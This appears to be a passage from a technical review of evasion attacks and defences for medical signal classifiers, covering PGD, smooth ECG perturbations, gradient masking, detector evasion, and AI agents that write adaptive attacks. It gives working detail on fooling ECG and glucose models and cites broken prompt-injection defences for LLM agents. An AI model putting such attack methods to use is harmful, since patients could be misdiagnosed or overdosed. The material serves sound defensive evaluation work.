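# Defences against evasion attacks on medical time-series classifiers: adversarial training, input sanitisation and how well they hold up

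## What is an evasion attack on a medical signal model, and who could carry one out?

An evasion attack deliberately changes the input to a trained model while it is in use, so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data. In medicine the input is often a time series, which is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the heart's voltage recorded hundreds of times a second or glucose levels recorded every five minutes. Software now uses these signals to classify heart rhythms, turn brain activity into commands for a machine, and forecast glucose so that an app can suggest an insulin dose. Someone who alters the signal before it reaches the software can make the software classify a dangerous rhythm as normal, while a cardiologist looking at the altered trace would notice nothing odd.

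### The signals and the datasets

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. A hospital machine records twelve views of the heart at once, called leads, while a smartwatch records one. ECG classifiers assign a whole recording, or each heartbeat, to a class such as normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* lists published models that sort unaltered heartbeats into five categories with accuracies of 98.1% and 99.4%. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, expected tens of millions of Americans to be wearing single-lead devices by the end of that year. Automation is useful because clinicians could not review that many traces, but it also means that a good share of them are classified without a human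 check.

The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's voltage, usually through electrodes on the scalp. Models use it to detect seizures, and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) use it, or signals from implanted electrodes, to operate a device. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe systems that translate thought into speech, text or device commands, and judge that security research lags well behind what the devices can do.

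A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) reports the glucose level of a person with diabetes about every five minutes. A model forecasts the level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and an app or an insulin pump acts on the forecast. In intensive care, models combine vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure with laboratory results to predict death or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Six public datasets recur in the research on attacks and defences:

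- PhysioNet 2017 holds 8,528 single-lead ECGs, 9 to about 60 seconds long, in four classes: normal, AF, other rhythm and noise.
- CPSC 2018 is the collection of 12-lead ECGs from the China Physiological Signal Challenge of that year.
- PTB-XL is a large German collection of ten-second, 12-lead clinical ECGs.
- MIT-BIH is an arrhythmia database from 47 patients, the figure given in *Interpatient ECG Heartbeat Classification with an Adversarial Convolutional Neural Network*, and researchers mostly use it to classify single heartbeats.
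- OhioT1DM follows 12 people with type 1 diabetes, with CGM readings, finger-stick tests, insulin doses and meals, as Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, summarise it.
- MIMIC covers more than 65,000 intensive-care and 200,000 emergency patients, with vital signs, laboratory results and medications at irregular intervals.

MIT-BIH and OhioT1DM are small in the number of people they cover, which is the measure of size that matters most here. A defence that works on twelve patients is unlikely to have been tested on an unusual one. *ROAST* also uses a dataset called "PhysioNet CinC", but that one contains sepsis data from intensive care, not the 2017 ECGs.

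### How an attacker finds the change

During training, a model adjusts its parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs lie from the correct labels. An attacker turns this procedure around: the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the signal to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a constrained maximisation. Given a signal x with the correct label y and a model f, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

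maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δₜ| ≤ ε at every sample t.

L is the loss, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, for example 0.02 mV at any sample. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole signal.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the signal gives, for each sample, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one full-sized step in that direction:

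x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

The sign function throws away the size of each entry in the gradient and keeps only its plus or minus, so every sample moves by the full ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, each of size α, and recomputes the gradient every time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y))).

Here "clip" pulls any sample that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

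Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many samples, which is easiest to see in a model that only sums weighted samples. For example, the model might take 1,000 ECG samples, which is two seconds at 500 samples a second, and give each a weight of size 0.01 per millivolt, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants a lower score reduces every sample with a positive weight by 0.02 mV and raises every sample with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 off the score, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2. If the model reports AF whenever the score is above zero, a recording that scored 0.15 now scores −0.05 and is classified as normal. On standard ECG paper, a change of 0.02 mV is a fifth of a millimetre high.

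Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.006 (0.0002 times the square root of 1,000), some thirty times less than the attack, because most of its positive and negative contributions cancel. A classifier that copes well with muscle noise and loose electrodes may therefore have no protection against a deliberate change. Longer recordings also help the attacker. With weights of the same size, the same 0.02 mV could move the score by 2 in a recording ten times as long. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and cited FGSM's success against them as evidence.

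PGD is the most common algorithm for finding these changes under a per-sample limit, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. There is some reason to trust it as a test. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, and the conjecture gives no assurance where a defence has made the gradients useless to the attacker.

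FGSM and PGD need full knowledge of the model they are computed on, so they are white-box attacks when that model is the target. A black-box attacker either sees only the target's outputs or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that the same change also fools the target. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search tool for building attacks from inputs on which gradients are awkward to use, such as tables that mix numbers with categories. The tool applies permitted edits to a real input one after another, keeps those that bring the model closest to an error, and enforces user-set limits, such as a plausible range for each value. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) later applied the tool to glucose time series.

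### Square waves, and the attack that removed them

FGSM and PGD were developed on images, and they leave visible marks on an ECG because they use the sign of the gradient. FGSM moves every sample by +ε or −ε. PGD can stop at intermediate values, but a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign soon reaches the limit and stays there. With steps of 1 and a budget of 10, that takes ten steps. The resulting perturbation looks like a square wave, with flat stretches at the top and bottom of the budget and vertical jumps between them. Hardly anyone would notice it in an image, where each value is the shade of one pixel. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, plotted the same pair of number series as greyscale images and as curves, and the difference was far more visible in the curves. Hearts do not produce square waves, so a cardiologist who sees one will suspect the recording.

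Han and colleagues solved this with the smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). The attacker still adjusts a raw change, θ, but the model never receives θ directly. The method passes θ through five Gaussian kernels, each of which replaces a sample by a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a bell curve. It then adds the mean of the five smoothed versions to the ECG:

x′ = x + ⅕ (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + θ∗K₃ + θ∗K₄ + θ∗K₅).

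The kernels are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples wide, with standard deviations from 1 to 10 samples. PGD now optimises θ, clipping its values to between −ε and ε. Because the gradient passes through the smoothing, PGD tends to find changes that still raise the loss after smoothing. Smoothing a finished PGD attack instead would average away part of the sample-to-sample pattern that made it work. Smoothing also keeps the perturbation within the ε limit, since a weighted average of numbers between −ε and ε cannot fall outside that range. The experiments used 20 steps of ordinary PGD to produce a starting θ and 40 further steps to refine it.

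Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that they had trained on 90% of PhysioNet 2017. On the remaining 10%, its accuracy averaged 0.88 across the three classes other than noise. They had full access to the network, which had no defence. For AF recordings, the attack aimed for the label "normal", the error most likely to leave a patient untreated; for the other classes, any wrong label counted as a success. SAP changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2020) is the historical starting point for research on ECG defences.

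Two specialists, one of them a cardiac electrophysiologist, then examined 250 pairs of original and attacked ECGs. On average, they judged that both ECGs belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs, so the attack had not changed the medical content. When asked to pick out the attacked ECG in a pair, they were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with SAP, where guessing would give about 50%. With only two readers, the 62% is a rough estimate, but the gap between it and 95% is unlikely to be due to chance.

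The attacks often survived small random changes. Han and colleagues took one attacked signal, added fresh random noise to the adversarial change, smoothed it again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network was wrong every time. Noise of this kind could still produce working attacks for 87.6% of the test recordings for which they had found an attack. The inputs that fool the network fill whole regions around an ECG, so a defence that adds a little random noise will often leave the signal in the same region.

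### Budgets, units and two kinds of accuracy

A success rate such as 74% applies to only one budget, and the budget in this experiment is not entirely clear because Han and colleagues give ε = 10 with no unit. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) cites them for a limit of 10 µV (0.01 mV). The attack in *SCAR* is a universal perturbation, one fixed change that fools a model on most inputs, and it may use 0.1 mV on some leads and 0.2 mV on others. Testing a defence at 0.01 mV therefore exposes it to only a tenth or a twentieth of the change that *SCAR* allows, depending on the lead.

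The attack budget, ε, is often given without units because many pipelines rescale the signal before passing it to the model, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An ε of 0.1 after rescaling corresponds to 0.02 mV if the recording's standard deviation was 0.2 mV, and 0.05 mV if it was 0.5 mV. The same ε can therefore allow different physical changes for different patients.

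The choice of measure matters as much as the unit. The formulas above limit the change to each sample separately, which is called an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the square root of the summed squares, so the attacker may concentrate the whole change in a single heartbeat. Moving all 1,000 samples by 0.02 mV gives an ℓ2 size of about 0.63 mV, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues doubt that either measure captures what people see in a curve. They prefer a smoothness measure, the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. A constant offset of any size scores zero on this measure, which suits an ECG because the diagnosis depends on the shape of the curve.

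For glucose, researchers often require only that a false reading be plausible. In the 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues let the attacker choose any value from 125 mg/dL (180 after a meal) to 499 mg/dL, the highest in the dataset. This allows much larger changes than are typical in ECG attacks, so the success rates don't measure the same thing as those for ECG.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated budget. If the ECG network classifies 88 of 100 recordings correctly and the attack flips 74% of those, its clean accuracy is 88% and its robust accuracy is about 23%. Many papers instead report the attack's success rate, which usually excludes recordings that the model misclassified before the attack.

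### Where an attacker could stand

Besides knowing the model, an attacker must be able to change the signal at one of several points between the patient's skin and the model.

An attacker who interferes at the electrode needs no access to any computer but has the least control. Chen and colleagues considered electromagnetic interference, which earlier researchers had used to corrupt the readings of cardiac devices. Such an attacker does not know exactly when the recording starts, so the change to the signal may arrive at the wrong point in the heartbeat. The ECG machine filters out slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, along with any part of the attack in those bands. The attacker also has to design the change using existing ECGs, then apply it to one that has not yet been recorded. Someone has to be near the patient, and every extra second of transmission raises the risk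 of discovery. Chen and colleagues accounted for timing and filtering in their optimisation by averaging over many random time shifts and removing the filtered bands from the change in advance. They reported a success rate of 99.64%, but only in simulation, because they lacked the equipment for a physical trial. For diabetes, *GlucOS* (2024) includes an attack without electronics, in which someone steers the patient's glucose readings by serving them measured amounts of carbohydrate, for instance at a restaurant.

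An attacker who exploits the wireless link between sensor and phone can control the readings exactly. Elnawawy and colleagues based their 2024 case study on known Bluetooth weaknesses that let an attacker intercept CGM readings and pass on false ones. Because Bluetooth has a short range, this attacker must also be near the patient, but does not need to touch the sensor.

Even if an attacker can only read the data on a compromised phone, they can use the insulin doses, mealtimes and finger-stick results the patient has typed in to choose false glucose values that fit the rest of the record. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that manufacturers who test each device separately will miss this risk. The leak looks minor on its own compared with a glucose meter that accepts false data, but combining the two makes a much more effective attack than using the meter alone.

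An attacker is best placed when they can alter the recording file before it is analysed. They then have the complete recording and as much time as the computation needs, as SAP assumes. In *ECGadv*, Chen and colleagues imagine a cardiologist with access to patients' records, or a hacker who intercepts uploads to a cloud service, and their white-box attack from this position succeeded 99.9% of the time. According to the paper, small perturbations have an advantage over swapping in another patient's ECG because they preserve the patient's own pattern. ECGs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so a system that compares a new recording with the patient's earlier ones would catch a swap.

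Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have similar weak points. Bagley and colleagues describe them in the supply chain, the chip, wireless links, cloud servers and the machine-learning model that decodes the signal.

Attackers' motives vary with where they can alter the signal. Someone with access to the stored file may want money. The main example in *ECGadv* is a clinic that exaggerates a patient's symptoms to get a claim past an insurer's automatic check. Han and colleagues add a sponsor or investigator who wants to bias a clinical trial, and they also mention attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators that depend on ECG interpretation. With insulin pumps, the concern is physical harm, because an overdose drives glucose dangerously low and, as *GlucOS* points out, insulin cannot be removed from the body once delivered. Fraud seems closest to the attack that most papers study, because the fraudster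 often has legitimate access to the file and needs the change to go unnoticed if the file is reviewed. An attacker who wants to injure a patient has less reason to keep the change small, unless a plausibility check or detector could catch it.

There is little evidence of attacks outside the laboratory, and what exists concerns whether attackers could get access. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by late 2022. They found published vulnerabilities in sensors or cameras compatible with several of the devices, while others were exposed through Bluetooth or their internet connection. For 11 of the 20, they could not identify any security guideline the manufacturer had followed. However, they had to guess the algorithm where a manufacturer had not disclosed it, and they state that a known attack on a type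 of algorithm does not prove that a given product is vulnerable. Their own attack ran on public data against a stand-in for a commercial glucose app. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that Han and colleagues thought a hacker would struggle to repeat their attack on data from a real device such as a smartphone, because it requires direct access to the data. These findings show that the necessary access is available in places, but not how often, if ever, anyone has used an evasion attack on a working medical system.

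### What a defence has to deliver

A defence should keep robust accuracy high at a stated perturbation budget, in physical units. It should do so against both fixed attacks, which are chosen without regard to the defence, and adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of it. It also has to leave clean accuracy nearly intact. If attacks are rare, almost every signal the model handles is genuine, so a defence that lowers clean accuracy by five points means more misclassified signals from ordinary patients every day, in return for protection that most of them will never need.

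Delay matters for monitors and pumps. In *CPR*, a paper on ECG defences, Jia and Liao (2025) argue that randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of a signal and combines the answers, is too slow for real-time monitoring. They also criticise adversarial training for its heavy computation, but the developer does that computation before deployment, so it does not delay diagnosis.

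Any defence that flags suspicious signals will raise some false alarms. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues weigh these against missed attacks, because staff who get too many false alerts can respond more slowly to real ones. Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms when a device measures often. A CGM produces 288 readings a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises about three false alarms per patient per day.

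Defenders can train the model on attacked signals (adversarial training), alter the model itself, clean the signal before it reaches the model (input sanitisation), or flag suspicious inputs (detectors). They can also limit what a controller may do, or prove that no change to the signal within a set size limit can alter the output (certified robustness).

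## Why does a gain against a fixed attack often disappear when the attacker knows the defence?

A fixed attack tests only one way of searching for a harmful change to the input. An attacker who fails with one search can try another, so the patient's safety depends on whether a harmful change exists within the allowed perturbation size. Many defences disrupt the search without removing the harmful changes. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, where a few groups attacked published defences again with better methods.

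### Rounding: a defence that only hides the gradient

Suppose a model reads a single voltage and changes its answer from "normal" to "abnormal" at 0.45 mV. A defence first rounds the voltage to the nearest 0.1 mV to try to remove small changes. The true reading is 0.42 mV, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.05 mV, to any value from 0.37 to 0.47 mV.

The inputs 0.419, 0.42 and 0.421 all round to 0.4, so a tiny change in the input doesn't change the loss, and the gradient is exactly zero. Each PGD step then adds α · sign(0) = 0. The input stays at 0.42 however many steps the attack takes, so the defence appears to hold, even with a budget of 5 mV.

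Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a remedy, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the signal forward through the real defence. When computing the gradient backwards, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that resembles it. Rounding returns roughly what it receives, so the identity function will do. With g for the rounding and f for the model,

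∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

If the model's score rises steadily with voltage, its gradient at 0.4 mV is positive. With steps of 0.025 mV, the input goes from 0.42 to 0.445 mV, which still rounds to 0.4, and then to 0.47 mV, which rounds to 0.5. The model's answer changes, and the input is still within the budget.

Rounding switches from 0.4 to 0.5 at 0.45 mV, so the classifier's answer changes at the same point as it did without the defence. Here the rounding removed the attacker's gradient without giving any protection, which is called gradient masking.

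BPDA's approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The smooth substitute must also be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) add in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the method suits functions that are already almost differentiable and does not work for arbitrary ones.

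### Random defences and very long computations

A defence can also make the gradient unreliable by changing the input at random each time, for example by adding noise or deleting samples. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws t₁, …, tₙ at every step:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

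If the draws are independent, the random error in the estimate falls by a factor of the square root of the number of draws, so 40 draws make it about six times smaller. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence that randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. The defence's developers had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

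An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the defence's random choices while it computes the perturbation. Mixup inference, for example, blends each input with other images and averages the model's answers. Its original adaptive attack averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had already failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending step. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same model reached without blending. Averaging gradients over random choices, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), would not be enough against a defence that also rounds, because rounding makes every gradient zero. The attacker then combines EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the zero gradient with a usable estimate.

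Some defences correct the input in a long loop before classifying it. Differentiating through hundreds of iterations can make the gradient vanish or explode. BPDA often avoids this problem. An attacker can also search only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

An attacker can also use a decision-based attack, which needs no gradients, only the label that the system returns. In the rounding example, random guessing is enough, because a fifth of the values between 0.37 and 0.47 lie above 0.45. Guessing is impractical for a recording with thousands of samples, so practical attacks start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it closer to the original.

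Transfer attacks also avoid the defence's gradients, but they are a weak test unless the substitute model is very similar to the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A failed transfer attack is therefore little evidence about a defence that claims a robust accuracy of 50% or less.

### Attacks that never met the defence

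The simplest error is to compute the attack on the undefended model and then put the defence in front of it. One image defence compressed each picture by keeping only its largest frequency components, as a filter might for an ECG. Its developers attacked the undefended classifier, compressed the resulting images and found that most attacks no longer worked. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could alter 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression when computing the attack, which was easy because every part of it was differentiable. The attack then needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defence.

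Adversarial training can fail in a related way when the training attack is weak, because the model may learn to make its gradients less useful to that attack instead of learning to classify altered inputs. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no thresholds. Because the encoding has no gradient, its developers devised a special attack, trained the model on seven steps of it, and measured 80% robust accuracy against the same attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training with PGD and no encoding kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

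Established defences can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature survey by an independent researcher, cites 2025 findings that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, does so under some training settings. It also cites 2025 findings that the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers collapses once the attacker computes their gradients correctly.

### Too few steps, or too small a budget

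A sound attack can fail because it stops too early. One defence trained several models to disagree with each other, and the group kept 48.4% accuracy in its original evaluation, which used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starts per image. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and to zero when repeated. None of these attacks exploited a weakness specific to the defence. The 60 steps that Han and colleagues used for SAP were enough against an undefended ECG network, but could be far too few against a defended one.

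The attacker's budget can also be too small to test the defence. If the attacker in the rounding example had only 0.02 mV, they could reach a value of at most 0.44, and the output would stay "normal" with or without the defence. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the undefended model's accuracy at the same budget is reported alongside it.

### Detectors that the attack did not have to pass

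A detector looks strong against an attacker who is trying only to fool the classifier. PGD raises the classifier's loss as far as it can, which tends to make the classifier abnormally confident in its wrong answer, and a detector can learn to spot that. But a less confident wrong answer still fools the classifier, so an attacker who knows about the detector can aim for one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detectors they tested by choosing a suitable loss for each.

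The usual way to do this is with a joint loss over model and detector:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x + δ), within the budget,

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much the attack cares about it. Writing a good joint loss is harder than it looks, because the terms can pull against each other. One group of developers combined four terms with almost no weighting between them, and their attack mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues broke the same detector with a much simpler procedure: make a confidently misclassified image, then use a binary search to slide it back towards the original until both of the detector's checks pass.

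Another approach is to pick a genuine input from a different class and alter x until the model's internal scores match that input's. Any statistic computed from those scores then looks ordinary. One detector, which tests how the scores respond to added noise, had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Score matching cut this to 17%, and averaging over the noise cut it to zero, while the classifier was wrong every time. Zero is below the detector's rate of false alarms on clean images.

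### What the re-evaluations left standing

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The defence that kept 55% was tested only on handwritten digits, a much easier task. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not push their accuracy below what their developers had claimed, which was 47% for PGD training and 15% for a variant tested at half the perturbation budget.

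According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. The table gives robust accuracy for those tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, because these results can be compared directly. The attack budget is about 3% of the brightness range, or 1% for the group of models trained to disagree.

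| Defence | Reported by its developers, or reproduced with their attack | After a better adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Many yes-or-no classifiers combined as an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several models trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing the image | 35% | 15% |
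| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier checked by adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

Most of the rows that keep some accuracy in the last column involve adversarial training, including mixup inference, whose base model was adversarially trained. This is the main reason to take adversarial training more seriously than the other defences. However, it does not guarantee that a defence added to it will hold up. Adversarial training normally keeps over 40% accuracy, but it kept almost none when combined with the defence in the first row.

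The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed that the attacks worked, so these results are hard to dismiss as the work of hostile reviewers. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the defences were inadequately tested, but do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. An "adaptive attack" section in an ECG paper is therefore a start, but the reader still has to check what the attack optimised.

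### Evaluation advice and AutoAttack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the recurring mistakes into a checklist. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and warn against following it blindly, because each item has to make sense for the defence being tested. They also mention that rebuilding the defences for the 2018 re-evaluation took five times longer than attacking them. Claims are much easier to check when developers publish their code and trained models.

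Athalye and colleagues advise evaluators who run several attacks to count an input as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose two attacks each flip 30 of 100 recordings, and no recording falls to both. Reporting either attack alone gives 70% robust accuracy, but a real attacker would try both on each recording, so the correct figure is 40%.

AutoAttack applies this rule with a standard set of attacks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. The set has no settings to tune, so users cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. By Talluri's account, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for all but one of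 more than 50 models, often by over ten percentage points. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) later automated the choice of attacks within the set.

AutoAttack is a good minimum test for a plain classifier, but it is still a fixed attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with their own tailored attacks on four defences that both had been used to evaluate. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to a system with a detector. None of its four attacks produces a smooth, physiological-looking change to an ECG, so it does not replace a test with SAP.

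### Can software design the adaptive attack?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because each defence needs its own attack. Language-model agents might change this, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on 51 implementations of image defences from 46 papers, and on 24 tidy versions written for a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut accuracy to below half its value on clean images.

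The agent had to run the defended model, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then extend that attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the preprint, it ran 31 of the 51 real implementations, made 22 differentiable, and completed the FGSM step for 13 and the PGD step for 11, so it broke 21% of them. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, this was almost always because a component had no obvious smooth substitute, which is the problem BPDA addresses. In one case the agent made up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. On the tidy versions, the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, which suggests that messy research code was as much of an obstacle for the agents as the attacks were.

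In the conference version of the same work, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the combined results of several agents rose to 37% of real defences broken and 87% of tidy ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. These models date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models, and proposes such automated research as the minimum test for any defence.

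Other work on language models gives less consistent results. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in text and broke them all, using an attack designed for each. *AutoDojo* (2026), which automates attacks of this kind, roughly doubled the success rate against some defences, in one case from 6.6% to 14.8%, but made little progress against two others. Signals are probably easier to attack automatically than text because, like images, they consist of continuous numbers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break image defences far more effectively than any human could by hand, while skilled people still beat automated attacks on language models.

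The agents in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees, so developers of an ECG defence could run one before publishing. If the agent failed to break the defence, that would be weak evidence that the defence is sound.

### How far the lesson carries over to signals

The mechanisms above apply to time series as well as images. Rounding removes the gradient whether the input is a voltage or a pixel's brightness, and an attack limited to ten steps ends early on either kind of data.

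One of the re-evaluated defences works on time series, in this case speech recordings. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and raises an alarm if the result differs from the start of the full transcript. Its developers had tested it against three adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the full recording and its opening together, using openings of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the length so that the attack would still work if the defence chose the cut at random. The attack succeeded every time, and the defence increased the median size of the change it needed by only about 12%, from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

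Still, results from one audio defence and some twenty image defences do not show that any particular ECG or EEG defence fails. An attacker who must keep a change smooth has fewer options than one who can alter each pixel freely, and a defence might exploit that. Physiological signals also repeat from beat to beat, which could give a defender redundancy that a photograph lacks. Even so, if a medical defence has been tested only against fixed attacks, it is reasonable to expect that it will lose much of its gain under an adaptive one. Measuring the loss requires an adaptive attack on that specific defence.

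### Warning signs to check in any paper

Athalye and colleagues list the first five signs below. The others follow from the failures described above.

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD. Many steps should never do worse than one, so the PGD attack is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats the white-box attack. For thermometer encoding, a transfer attack left 67% accuracy where the developers' white-box attack had left 80%.
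- Accuracy never reaches zero, however large the budget. One image defence kept nearly 40% when the budget was half the brightness range, enough to turn every picture the same grey. On an ECG, the equivalent is a budget large enough to flatten the trace.
- Random noise finds errors within the budget that PGD misses.
- A much larger budget barely raises the attack's success rate.
- The adaptive attack does no better than the fixed one, which usually means that it was poorly adapted.
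- The attack uses 10 to 40 steps from a single start, with no evidence that more would change the result.
- The paper gives no accuracy for the undefended model at the same budget, or states the budget without a unit.

An evaluation can seem sound and still overestimate a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained detectors from 30% to 11% by correcting the loss function of the attack used to test them. The original loss function directed part of the attack at detectors that played no part in the decision. When the team first read about the defence, they thought its developers had done everything right and expected it to hold.

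## How much does adversarial training protect ECG classifiers?

Adversarial training held up better than the other defences in the re-tests on images, but its record on ECGs is mixed. It protected one single-lead classifier well against small attacks while barely reducing its clean accuracy. In a 12-lead classifier, it lowered clean accuracy by 22 percentage points and gave little protection.

### The objective, the training loop and the cost

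Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered signals, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made each signal as harmful as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δₜ| ≤ ε at every sample t ].

The maximisation inside the brackets is the evasion attack, and the minimisation outside them is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers use PGD to approximate it. The loop runs as follows:

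1. Take a batch of ECGs with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run K steps of PGD on each ECG.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked ECGs, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack it from scratch, because the new parameters have new weak points.

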